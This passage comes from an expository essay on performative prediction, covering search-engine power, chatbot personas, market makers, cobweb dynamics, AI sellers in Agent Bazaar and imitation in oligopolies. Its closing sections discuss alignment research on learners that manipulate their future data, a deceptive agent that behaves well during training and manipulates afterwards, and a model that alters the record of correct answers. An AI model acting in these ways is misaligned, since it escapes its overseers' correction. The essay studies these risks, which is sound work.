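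Researchers disagree about whether to aim for the performatively optimal point. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it as typically more desirable than the stable point, because it gives the lowest risk, and they review many algorithms for finding it. Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasters to end up at stable points, because forecasts there are honest. The disagreement is partly about what the loss leaves out. Taking the model's effects into account is good planning if the loss includes everything the operator and the public care about. But if the loss measures only predictive accuracy, the optimal model may make the world easy to predict at the expense of the people living in it.

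The survey gives the example of American school districts that predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those at risk. Suppose a school helps every student with a forecast below 30%, and a particular student has a 5% chance of graduating without help and a 40% chance with it. No forecast can match this student's actual chance, because a forecast below 30% raises it to 40% and any other forecast leaves it at 5%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 30%. Its expected error is 0.11, compared with at least 0.25 for any forecast that would get the student help. An algorithm that searched for the optimal point would therefore choose 30% if the district scored it only on accuracy, leaving the student with a 5% chance of graduating. If the district scored it on how many students graduate, it would choose a forecast below 30% so that the student got help.

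### Many predictors and one population

The theory also has a counterpart to Cournot's result about many small sellers. Hardt and colleagues consider n firms that each take full account of their own influence. The firms share the same loss function, and each person uses one firm, chosen at random. Each firm then has at most 1/n of a monopolist's power, P. In a symmetric equilibrium, each firm's model comes within L·P/n of being the best fit to the data that the firms together produce. As n grows, the firms approach a performatively stable point, even though none of them is trying to act as a price taker.

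In the crowdfunding example, suppose that n analysts each have an equal share of the backers as followers, and that the average of their forecasts moves the odds with a total influence of ε = 0.4. One analyst alone announces 0.8. Two competing analysts each announce 0.65, ten announce 0.607, and a hundred announce 0.6007, which is effectively honest. If the analysts agree to minimise their combined error, they all announce 0.8, however many there are.

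Oesterheld and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of a prediction market where traders bet on an event that the market's forecast can influence. If each trader has little weight in the market, the market's forecast ends up close to honest.

With collusion or a single dominant firm, the result can be very different, because stable and optimal points can be arbitrarily far apart. Competition also affects only the incentive to steer, so a hundred independent companies could still settle at a stable point that is bad for their users, as the newspaper could by predicting a bank run that then happens. No single company would have enough influence to move away from that point.

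### Measuring power on a search engine

Performative power is the maximum effect over all actions, so one action with a measurable effect is enough to show that some exists. Hardt and colleagues used this to turn existing research into lower bounds on performative power. A 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam estimated that an advertisement gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the top slot than in the next one, a 21% increase on the lower slot's average.

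Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, then ran their own experiment. It was motivated by the European Commission's case against Google, which was fined €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results. The researchers wrote a browser extension that changed the results page before the user saw it. For each Google search, the extension chose at random between the normal page and six altered ones. Some alterations swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or the boxes that display products for sale. On Bing, the only alteration swapped the top two results. The extension took about 40 milliseconds, and in early tests users gave no sign of noticing the changes.

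Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks from 85 people, and 45,625 clicks remained after cleaning. On Google, the result that normally came first received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a relative fall of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, which is well over half. So Google's performative power over whether a searcher clicks the top result is at least 0.27, on a scale where 1 would mean complete control.

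The combined effect was larger. In searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it appeared one place lower and with the usual boxes and advertisements, compared with when it kept its place and appeared without them. Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such searches, so this figure rests on much less data than the others. The evidence from Bing is weaker still, because it covers only about 600 searches.

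The research team had personally contacted the 85 participants, who may not represent search users in general. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom, so the main result is less likely to be peculiar to this group.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate Google's power over another company by multiplying the effect on clicks by the share of the company's visitors it applies to. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, and the site is among the top two results for 70% of those. If rearranging the page removes about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. This is the same share-times-sensitivity calculation used for a small system's influence, here with a measured sensitivity.

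The experiment also illustrates how a price taker can preserve its own past choices. In every arrangement tested, whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with, so each of these orders is close to performatively stable. Google's normal order seems to contain information about relevance, because its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first. But the fact that the top result got the most clicks is, on its own, very weak evidence that it was the most relevant.

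These results measure how Google could affect clicks. They don't show that Google chooses its rankings to steer people, or cover slower effects, such as changes in what people want to search for.

### Influence in conversation

Independent measurements are still scarce. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that platforms constantly run large experiments but rarely disclose them, so outsiders rely on improvised tools such as browser extensions.

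*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot platform that compared a warm, empathetic persona with a more neutral one. The warm persona increased the number of chat rounds by 24.2%, the time users spent by 10.6% and the number of sessions by 8.1%. Li and colleagues do not present this effect as performative power, but it fits the definition. If z is the number of chat rounds, the difference in z between the two personas is a lower bound on the operator's power over users who currently have the neutral one.

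The warm persona also led users to produce 12.3% more files, so some of the extra conversation may have been useful to them. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm, and that inferring harm from power requires further argument about what the measured change means for people.

Conversation also gives an operator many more options than reordering a list, as a search engine can. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) observes that the model answering a shopper's question also selects which products to highlight and how to describe them, and can adapt its wording during the conversation. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in their model of people who adjust to a classifier, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. A lower bound from two fixed personas may therefore be far below the effect a chatbot could have by adapting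 to each user.

### When the thing influenced is a price

In financial markets the comparison with price takers becomes literal. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, study dealers who continually offer to buy and sell an asset and profit from the gap between their two prices. The midpoint between a dealer's offers, r, reflects what the asset is worth to that dealer. The paper assumes that the market price, s, drifts towards the midpoint used by the dominant strategy. Over a short time dt, the expected change in the price is

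ε(r − s) dt,

and random noise comes on top. Here ε is the speed at which the price follows the dealers, and it can be any positive number.

Suppose the price is $100 and most dealers believe it will rise by 50 cents over the next day. They set their offers around $100.50 and move them closer to the market price as the day goes on. If ε is 1 per day, this behaviour alone raises the expected closing price to $100.25, which is half the rise the dealers predicted. A trader who understands this will value the asset at $100.25 and sell to the others. The paper finds that the only stable strategy in this setting is to have no opinion about the direction of the price.

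A dealer's inventory can have the same effect as a belief. In a standard strategy that Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published in 2008, dealers who hold too much of an asset lower their offers until they have sold some. The strategy assumes that the price moves at random regardless of what the dealers do. If most dealers use it and the price follows their offers, the price will predictably fall whenever they hold too much.

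Kleitsikas and colleagues simulated this market 1,000 times for each setting. As ε increased, the standard strategy earned less, while a strategy that accounted for the predictable drift earned more. The second strategy was clearly ahead once ε exceeded about 4. These results depend on an assumed link between offers and prices, which the paper doesn't estimate from real markets.

The paper calls the more profitable strategy "performatively optimal", but the rest of the literature uses that term differently. The strategy is the best response to the drift that other dealers cause. It takes their stock as given and leaves out the trader's own effect on the price, so a trader using it is still a price taker, but with a better forecast. The extra profit comes from understanding how offers and prices affect each other.

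If every dealer uses such a strategy, they can reach an equilibrium in which each dealer's offers are the best response to the drift they jointly cause. With ε = 1 and a day of trading left, a dealer in this equilibrium lowers its offers by 72% more than it would under the standard strategy with the same stock. Each dealer expects the price to fall and wants to sell sooner, and their lower offers make the price fall further. A single dealer large enough to cause the whole drift would have a reason to lower its offers by less, because each cut reduces the value of its remaining stock. If it ignored that effect, it would keep driving that value down.

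## What happens when a large agent keeps treating prices as fixed

The dealer that ignored its own effect on the price kept driving down the value of its stock, because its trades still moved the price. This mistake matters little for a small agent, whose choices barely affect prices. But a large agent that treats prices as fixed will keep facing price changes caused by its own earlier choices, and may react to them as though something else had caused them.

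### Sellers who follow the last price

In the 1930s economists used the cobweb model to explain why the prices of farm goods such as pigs and corn swing. Farmers have to decide how much to produce before they know the price. If they expect the latest price to last, they produce too much after a high price and too little after a low one. On a graph of prices and quantities, the path looks like a cobweb.

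The endless alternation between $40 and $80 described earlier is a cobweb in which every seller follows the last price. To see how size matters, suppose that only one large seller does so, while all the others make their competitive quantity every time. Suppose also that buyers are less flexible than before, so that each extra unit lowers the price by $2:

P = 180 − 2Q.

The competitive outcome is still 60 units at $60. Let s be the large seller's share of the industry's capacity, and b the slope of demand, which is 2 here. If the last price was a dollar too high, the large seller produces s units too many, and the next price is b × s dollars too low. Each round therefore multiplies the price error by −b × s. The following example shows what happens after a single bad harvest raises the price to $70.

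| Round | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| 1 | $58 | $50 | $40 |
| 2 | $60.40 | $70 | $100 |
| 3 | $59.92 | $50 | $0 |
| 4 | $60.02 | $70 | $180 |

The seller follows the same rule in all three cases, but its errors develop differently depending on its share of capacity. With a tenth of the capacity, each error is a fifth the size of the one before. With half, the error stays the same size, and with all of it, the error doubles each time until the price hits zero.

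A hundred small sellers who all follow the last price have the same effect as one large seller who does. The pig cycle, for example, came from small farms. A small seller's habit of following the last price is harmless only if most other sellers behave more steadily.

A large price taker can still treat the price as fixed and avoid the swings if it learns to predict the price, including the part that its own output causes. Hommes (2005) explains in *Heterogeneous Agent Models* that the price stays at its equilibrium in every period if all producers forecast it correctly.

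Sellers who forecast well also steady the market, because they cut back when they see a glut coming. If the other sellers foresee each price and adjust to it, Hommes's equations give a multiplier of −s/(1.5 − s) in our market. Errors then stop shrinking only when the large seller has at least three quarters of the capacity, instead of half.

Forecasting may cost more than it earns, though. A seller with 1% of the capacity who predicts the price correctly, instead of assuming the last one will hold, earns an extra 2 cents when the price changes by $2 and an extra $2 when it changes by $20. If a good forecast costs 50 cents, sellers have no reason to buy one while prices are calm. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) studies sellers who choose between forecasting rules according to past performance. When sellers switch quickly to whichever rule has earned more, the price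 can fluctuate irregularly. While prices are calm, sellers switch to the cheaper rule, which brings back the swings and makes forecasting profitable again.

*Rational expectations (may) lead to complex dynamics in a Muthian cobweb model* (Naimzada and Pireddu, 2020) adds perfect forecasters to a market of optimists, pessimists, and sellers who always expect the equilibrium price. Adding them widened the range of conditions in which the price could settle, but under some other conditions it replaced a regular two-step cycle with chaotic movement.

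Real producers may be less short-sighted than the model assumes. Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler objected in 1935 that pig farmers consider several years of prices. In our market, a seller with all the capacity would end the swings by expecting the average of the last three prices. In laboratory markets that C. P. Wellford ran in 1989, prices moved towards equilibrium even where the cobweb model predicted growing swings, although they varied more than in the markets where it predicted stability.

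### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A company that regularly refits a model to its latest data is in much the same position as a seller who follows the last price. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when this retraining settles at a performatively stable point. They proved that it does if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss must rise as the parameters move away from the best fit. The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the parameters or the data. High curvature helps because a shift in the data then moves the best fit less.

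Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. The cobweb is a special case in which a seller refits a price forecast to the last price, using squared error. Here β/γ = 1 and the sensitivity ε is b × s, so the theorem requires b × s to be below 1, which is the limit in the table.

Convergence can be slow when εβ/γ is close to 1. By the theorem's formula, 6 retrainings are enough to reduce the distance from the stable point a hundredfold when εβ/γ is 0.2, but it may take about 460 when it is 0.99. Perdomo and colleagues also show by example that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

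The theorem covers a single model. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds predicting a price that their own trades affect. In this setting, higher predictions push the outcome down, and each learner has a numerical level of influence, which the paper compares to a fund's capital. After each round, every learner adjusts its model by an amount that depends on its learning rate.

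Under some technical conditions, the learners settle at the stable point if their learning rates are low enough. But for any fixed learning rate, there is a total influence above which the system can become chaotic, meaning that two runs can repeatedly come very close together and then separate again. One simulation was chaotic with a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05. The paper's formulas imply that, with the total influence held at 14, the stable point in this example stops attracting nearby models at a learning rate of about 0.032. If the learning rate is instead held at 0.05, this happens at a total influence of about 8.5.

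That total could come from one enormous fund or from 850 funds with an influence of 0.01 each. In our market, splitting the industry among more sellers leaves the total unchanged. But if each new fund brings its own capital, the total grows, so a market can become unstable as more funds join, however cautious each of them is. The proof of chaos assumes, though, that all the learners start with the same model and use the same learning rate, so they behave like one large learner.

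### What newer results relax

Later work has loosened the condition on retraining by using more than the latest data, which helps just as averaging helped the pig farmers. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that fitting a model to the last two rounds of data raises the limit on a related measure of responsiveness by about 15%.

No method is likely to find a stable model quickly however strongly the data respond. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a single model that is close to stable can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast method. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. The result concerns the worst cases with many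 parameters, and we can still solve for the $60 equilibrium in our market by hand.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by not requiring a single model. The operator keeps every model from training and picks one at random for each prediction. The training method must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data. The mixture is then stable on average, however strongly or abruptly the data respond. In the example where the forecast jumped between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data instead of the latest data makes the forecasts gather around one half.

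Their result also covers several learners. It is compatible with the chaos that Piliouras and Yu found, because the learners in that work kept their learning rates fixed, whereas the standard no-regret version of gradient descent takes smaller and smaller steps. A stable mixture also gives the operator none of what it could gain by steering. It guarantees only that no single replacement model would have fitted the resulting data better on average.

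### A price war among language models

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) seems at first to show AI sellers causing the same kind of instability. In the experiment, five language-model firms sold one good for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 for each unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads, and decided each day what price to charge and how much stock to buy. About 30 customers arrived daily, looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest of them. A firm that ran out of cash left the market permanently.

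Karten and colleagues tested three models and ran each setting three times, so each bankruptcy rate describes only 15 firms. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67% of the GPT 5.4 firms went bankrupt. Firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, a pattern Karten and colleagues call "the Crash". None of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms failed, and their prices stayed at about twice the unit cost.

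These firms took their influence on prices into account. A firm that cuts its price to win customers is relying on the effect of that price, though it may well overlook how its rivals will respond. A price taker would stop producing if the price fell below its marginal cost. In the markets that collapsed, the surviving firms ended up charging about 3.5 times the unit cost, which suggests that they used their power over the price once they had it. The Crash therefore looks like a price war, closer to Bertrand's undercutting than to the cobweb.

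Selling below cost may still have been sensible on some days, because a firm that has already paid for its stock does better to sell it for 80 cents than not at all. If firms bought too much after a good day, the cobweb effect could also have contributed a little to the Crash. The published measures of bankruptcy, price, sales volume and volatility don't show how much each of these contributed.

The market's design probably causes some of the bankruptcies. The paper's profit formula also includes a daily tax of 5% of a firm's cash, so a firm that sells nothing goes bankrupt after about 51 days. If every customer sees all five prices, the firm with the lowest price can take all the sales, and the other four may fail without ever selling at a loss.

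This may explain why the simplest remedy worked only in some settings. Karten and colleagues told some firms to act as "stabilising firms", which hold their price above cost whatever their competitors do. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilisers out of five kept bankruptcies at 20% or below for all three models. When customers compared three firms, the Gemini markets needed five stabilisers to bring bankruptcies down to 7%. With three stabilisers, over 80% of the GPT firms failed. That is more than failed with none, though the difference could be as small as three firms. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% failed even when every firm was a stabiliser.

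Karten and colleagues got better results by training a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning, mostly in markets with several stabilising firms. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. The survival rate of competitors that had no instruction to stabilise anything also rose, from zero to 68%.

At this stable price, buyers paid more than the firms needed to cover their costs. The price settled near $2, while five firms sharing 30 customers equally would need only about $1.33 to cover their stock and overheads, before tax. A successful cartel would do well on the parts of the benchmark's overall score that reward steady prices, surviving firms and profit. The score does not reward low prices.

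### Forgone gain, instability and drift

A large agent that keeps treating prices as fixed can incur three separate costs, which fall on different people.

The forgone gain is a loss to the agent itself, such as the $600 that a price-taking monopolist gives up in the market with P = 120 − Q. For a predictor, this loss can be as large as possible, because *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point sometimes has the highest performative risk. This happens to the crowdfunding analyst when a campaign's natural chance of success is 50% and the analyst's influence is above one half. With an influence of 0.8, announcing certain success instead of the honest 50% would cut the expected error from 0.25 to 0.10. The public might be content for the analyst to forgo that improvement.

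Instability can also hurt the agent itself. When the large cobweb seller has half the capacity, it makes 35 units expecting a price of $70 and sells them at $50, then makes 25 units and sells them at $70. Its average profit is $825 a round, compared with $900 at the steady price. The other sellers earn the same on average as they would without the swings, and buyers gain slightly. The large seller therefore has a reason to improve its forecasts, though better forecasts won't necessarily lead it to start using its influence.

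Forgone gain and instability can occur separately. A monopolist that forecasts perfectly but still treats the price as fixed forgoes its $600 without causing any swings. In Piliouras and Yu's model, the stable point is also optimal, so learners who reach it forgo nothing, but they may never reach it.

Drift is an unintended change in whatever the agent influences. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin, and the same numbers could describe a lender. Suppose that 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would repay at equal interest rates. The lender charges more to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose also that a group's repayment rate rises by 0.3 points for every point the forecast is above 50%, and falls by 0.3 points for every point it is below. A first model that forecasts 60% and 40% then moves the repayment rates to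 63% and 37%. After the lender retrains the model on those results, the rates move to 63.9% and 36.1%. With further retraining they settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%, which widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to nearly 29.

A lender that minimised performative risk would widen the gap further, to 35 points, by forecasting 75% and 25%. In this case, price taking limits the drift but doesn't prevent it. The drift is also harder to notice than a price swing, because the lender's forecasts become exactly right as the process settles.

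Breaking up a large price taker would reduce only the forgone gain, since each smaller firm would have less to gain from using its influence. If ten lenders replaced the one and all retrained the same way, the gap would still grow to nearly 29 points. Likewise, ten sellers who followed the last price would cause the same swings as one.

The theory may also make drift look easier to reverse than it is. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people in the basic version react to each model as though it were the first one deployed. If the lender in that version went back to charging everyone the same rate, repayment rates would return at once to 60% and 40%. But real borrowers who defaulted because of a high interest rate would still have the default on their records.

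## Whether learning and selection produce price takers or price setters

The sellers and lenders in the last section mostly kept the same rule whatever happened to them, but real agents can change their rules or be replaced by agents with better ones. Whether an agent then starts to use its influence depends largely on who else benefits when it does.

### Two sellers and two ways to score them

Two sellers share the market with P = 120 − Q. As price takers, they each make 30 units, sell them at $60 and earn a profit of $900. Suppose one seller takes its effect on the price into account and cuts its output to 22.5 units, its best choice if the other stays at 30. The price rises to $67.50, and that seller's profit rises to $1,012.50. The other seller's profit rises more, to $1,125, because it sells all 30 of its units at the higher price.

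Selection on absolute profit favours withholding, because each seller keeps any change that raises its own profit. Selection on relative profit eliminates whichever seller earns less, which is the one that withheld, so it favours price taking even with only two sellers.

Adding sellers doesn't change this. When one of n price takers makes its most profitable cut in output, each rival gains exactly twice as much as the seller that made the cut. With a hundred sellers, that seller's profit rises by about 0.01% and each rival's by about 0.02%.

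A seller could also pursue relative profit deliberately. In the earlier formula for the conduct parameter, this means putting a weight of −1 on the other seller's profit, which makes θ equal to zero. Such a seller may fully understand its influence on the price, but it has no reason to raise the price because doing so helps its rival just as much. If the rival left, the seller would have an incentive to act as a monopolist.

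Price taking also loses its advantage if the two rules never compete in the same market. Suppose a developer tests each rule in its own simulated market with a single seller. With no rival to share the benefit of its higher price, the price setter earns $2,400, while the price taker earns $1,800. If the developer keeps the higher scorer, that will be the price setter.

### Copying the most profitable seller

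Firms often copy successful competitors, which is a form of selection on relative profit. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that this leads to the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome. In the model, each firm copies the output that earned the most in the previous period, but occasionally picks an output at random by mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the market spends almost all of its time at the competitive output.

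In our two-seller market, the proof takes a few lines. If the sellers make q₁ and q₂ units, the difference between their profits is

(q₁ − q₂) × (120 − 2Q).

So the larger seller earns more when total output is below 60, and the smaller one earns more when it is above 60.

Suppose both sellers make 20 units, as a cartel would, and earn $1,200 each. If one makes 30 by mistake, its profit stays at $1,200, but the other's drops to $1,000. The other seller therefore copies the mistake, and both end up with $900. Once both make 30, a seller that tries any other output earns less than the one that stays at 30, so it returns to 30. Only two simultaneous mistakes can move the market away from this outcome, and these become very rare compared with single mistakes.

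The sellers don't need to know anything about demand or believe that the price is fixed. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other situations, including shared resources. In the fishery described earlier, two crews that copied whichever earned more would end up fishing for 60 days in total, although both would do better at 40.

The theorem assumes that all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that even a tiny difference in fixed costs can undermine it. Suppose one of our two sellers has fixed costs $5 lower than the other's. If it happens to cut its output from 30 to 29.9, its profit lead shrinks by two cents, but it still earns more than the other seller. The other seller then copies the cut, mistaking the benefit of lower costs for a benefit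 of lower output. Repeated steps like this can bring both sellers down to the cartel output of 20.

People were harder to mislead with a bonus than simulated imitators were. The imitators had earned over 35% more when one of them had the bonus, but human sellers showed no such effect. Apesteguia and colleagues ran laboratory markets in which groups of three sellers played for 60 rounds, seeing one another's choices and profits but not the formula that produced them. Each seller would have made 20 units in a cartel, 30 as a Cournot seller and 40 as a price taker. Average output was 34.7 units in groups where one seller received a bonus every round and 34.1 in groups without a bonus. The most common choice in both was 40.

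### What sellers can see

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) reports a larger set of experiments, which varied the information that sellers received. Each version had six groups of four sellers, who played for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1 to make, so a cartel would produce 49.5 units in total, Cournot sellers 79.2 and price takers 99.

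| Knowledge of demand and costs | Saw each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 82.6 |
| Full | Yes | 91.6 |
| Partial | Yes | 96.4 |
| None | No | 93.6 |
| None | Yes | 138.9 |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions in which sellers knew the market fully and had a calculator to work out their most profitable output. Without information about individual rivals, total output stayed close to the Cournot level. When sellers could also see what each rival produced and earned, total output rose to about 63% of the way from the Cournot level to the competitive one. Standard theory predicts no increase, because this information doesn't change which output is most profitable.

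Imitation explains only part of the pattern. Sellers who knew nothing about the market or their rivals also produced a lot, partly because they started with very high outputs. Their figure of 138.9 probably reflects confusion, since they lost money in nearly every round. The average for sellers with partial knowledge leaves out one group in which a single seller repeatedly flooded the market. Among fully informed sellers who could see their rivals' profits, a minority copied the leader, but the most profitable response to the others' output was the strongest influence overall.

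Huck and colleagues also simulated sellers that compared their profit only with their own previous profit. Each seller kept changing its output in the same direction while its profit rose, and reversed direction when its profit fell. Four such sellers ended up producing about 14.4 units each, much closer to the cartel's 12.4 than to the Cournot output of 19.8. When they all happened to cut output together, all their profits rose, so they all kept cutting. Feedback on absolute profit can therefore produce something close to collusion among sellers that don't represent their influence on the price. The human sellers with equally little information didn't behave this way.

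The effect of imitation may also weaken over time. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) ran markets with the same demand and costs for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Sellers could see one another's profits, and both two-seller and four-seller markets were very competitive at first. In the two-seller markets, average output then fell from 37.2 units per seller in the first 50 rounds to 29.3 in the last 400, below the Cournot level of 33. Three of the six pairs sustained the cartel output. With four sellers, average output fell from 29.1 to 22.2 but stayed above the Cournot level of 19.8, and no group colluded permanently.

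Price taking that comes from imitation can be temporary when there are only two sellers. Each has just one rival to coordinate with, and both can eventually discover that they earn more if they both produce less.

### Parasites inside a learning system

In *Partial Agency*, Demski claims that selection processes reward partial agency by default. His main example is the supervised learner described earlier, a network that could make later questions easier by answering the current one slightly worse. Training weakens the parts of the network responsible for the worse answer. When an easy question arrives, training strengthens every part that helps to answer it, including parts that did nothing to make it easy, which Demski compares to parasites. The manipulative part takes all of the weakening but gets only some of the strengthening, so it may not gain enough to make up for the loss, and other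 parts can displace it.

This is the same free-rider problem as in the two-seller market. The manipulative part is like the seller that withholds, and the parasite is like the rival that sells 30 units at the higher price.

Demski makes the same argument about a predictor that weighs many hypotheses, giving more weight to those that assigned a higher probability to what happened. Suppose questions come in pairs. A manipulative hypothesis assigns the correct answer to the first question a probability of 40%, while an honest hypothesis assigns it 50%. When the manipulative hypothesis has most of the weight, its influence makes the second question easy, and both hypotheses assign the correct answer to that question 90%.

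Each pair of questions multiplies the manipulative hypothesis's weight by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the honest one's by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Only the ratio matters, because the predictor rescales the weights to add up to one. If the manipulative hypothesis starts with 99% of the weight, the honest one overtakes it after 21 pairs, and the manipulation then stops working. If the honest hypothesis now assigns 50% to each correct answer, its weight is multiplied by only 0.25 for each pair. Manipulation led to better predictions (0.36) than honesty without manipulation (0.25), but the manipulative hypothesis still lost because the honest one benefited from the manipulation without doing any itself.

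The argument fails if one component gets most of the benefit. Suppose the manipulation makes the follow-up question easy only for someone who knows exactly how it worked, so the honest hypothesis assigns the correct answer a probability of only 70%. The honest hypothesis's multiplier is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the manipulative hypothesis wins.

Demski recognises an exception of this kind for an inner optimiser, a part of a trained system that searches for ways to achieve some goal. Few other parts have the information needed to exploit what the optimiser does, so training keeps strengthening it. This resembles a merger between our two sellers, which leaves nobody outside to benefit from the higher price. Demski adds that an inner optimiser doesn't have to manipulate anything, because its goal might concern only the current question, or it might have no opportunity to affect later ones.

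Demski's later essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the learning classifier systems that the computer scientist John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these systems, small rules passed rewards back along the chain that had led to a good result. Some rules were parasites that accumulated rewards by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. A competing school avoided this problem by scoring entire sets of rules, which survived or failed together.

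Scoring the whole system removes the free riders inside it, but also gives the system any benefit from its own manipulation. The choice of what to score therefore affects whether a system learns to use its influence. Reinforcement learning can also credit an action for rewards that arrive long afterward. Demski notes that this lets a system coordinate with itself in a way supervised learning does not. But training is usually divided into episodes, and a system gets no credit for effects that appear after an episode ends.

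### Objections to the selection argument

Demski's claim is about what training rewards, so it doesn't settle what kind of agent training produces. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that a full agent might be simpler than a partial one, because ignoring some of one's effects is mathematically odd. Learning methods that favour simple solutions might then find full agents first. A full agent could also behave like a partial one during training, either because it cares little about the distant future or because it is being deceptive.

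Demski conceded that simplicity might produce manipulators in practice, but said they should eventually lose if training penalises manipulation. This reply works for an agent that manipulates during training, but not for a deceptive agent that waits until training is over, because that agent is never penalised.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, attributed partial agency to the way learning algorithms treat their data. They usually assume that each example is independent of the others, so they cannot represent the effect of one answer on a later question. Demski replied that the predictor with many hypotheses does not assume this and still has parasites.

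Shah's other objection is harder to answer. A model that can reason could work out everything in this debate for itself. If it is trying to maximise something simple about the world as a whole, it should then start using the influence its training ignored. Demski agreed that a very intelligent agent might change the rules of the game, and limited his claim to cases where the rules stay intact. This concedes a lot, because the most worrying systems are the ones most able to change the rules.

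Wei Dai, who also works on alignment, pointed out that the argument covers only influence on later questions. A model could try to tamper with the current one, for example by altering the computer's record of the correct answer. No parasite can take the benefit, because the answer that does the tampering also gets the better score. Hubinger thought training was unlikely to produce a model with such a complicated goal. Demski accepted the distinction, which means that a system can ignore the future without being a price taker in every respect.

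A commenter named Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the best performers in a population, would produce models that use their influence on later questions. A model that made later questions easier would score better on them and leave more copies. Demski answered that the rest of the population would get the easier questions too. Ofer withdrew the argument in November 2019.

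The retraction is correct when all members of a population face the same questions. But a member with its own environment keeps the benefit of what it does there, as the price setter with its own simulated market did. Experiments soon showed that this difference matters.

### Learners that discover their influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their scores by changing their own future data. They called the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it doesn't exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

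In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent kept predicting values near zero and did not exploit this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict. The scoring rule had not changed, and each learner's own updates still ignored the future.

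A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Training counted only the current round's points, so the agent should always have defected. Ordinary learners nearly always defected, but population-based training again made cooperation common. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent has learned to act on an incentive its designers meant to hide.

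Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the full point now goes to the learner that takes its place. The swapping deliberately creates Demski's parasites, and it reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the ordinary learners. In small populations with very frequent selection, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

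Failure also occurred without selection across a population. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs when trained to maximize only the current round's reward. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were high. It therefore attributed to the current move a reward that the previous move had produced. An agent can thus come to use its influence by mistaking which of its moves caused a reward.

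Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and affected which users came back. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also caused faster and larger changes in users' interests. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level population-based training caused less change.

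This fits the concern that more capable systems are more likely to find and use their influence, but the evidence comes from one small network in an artificial world designed to include the effect. Moving the learners between environments worked in the simpler tests but did not work well for the recommender.

### Training on users' approval

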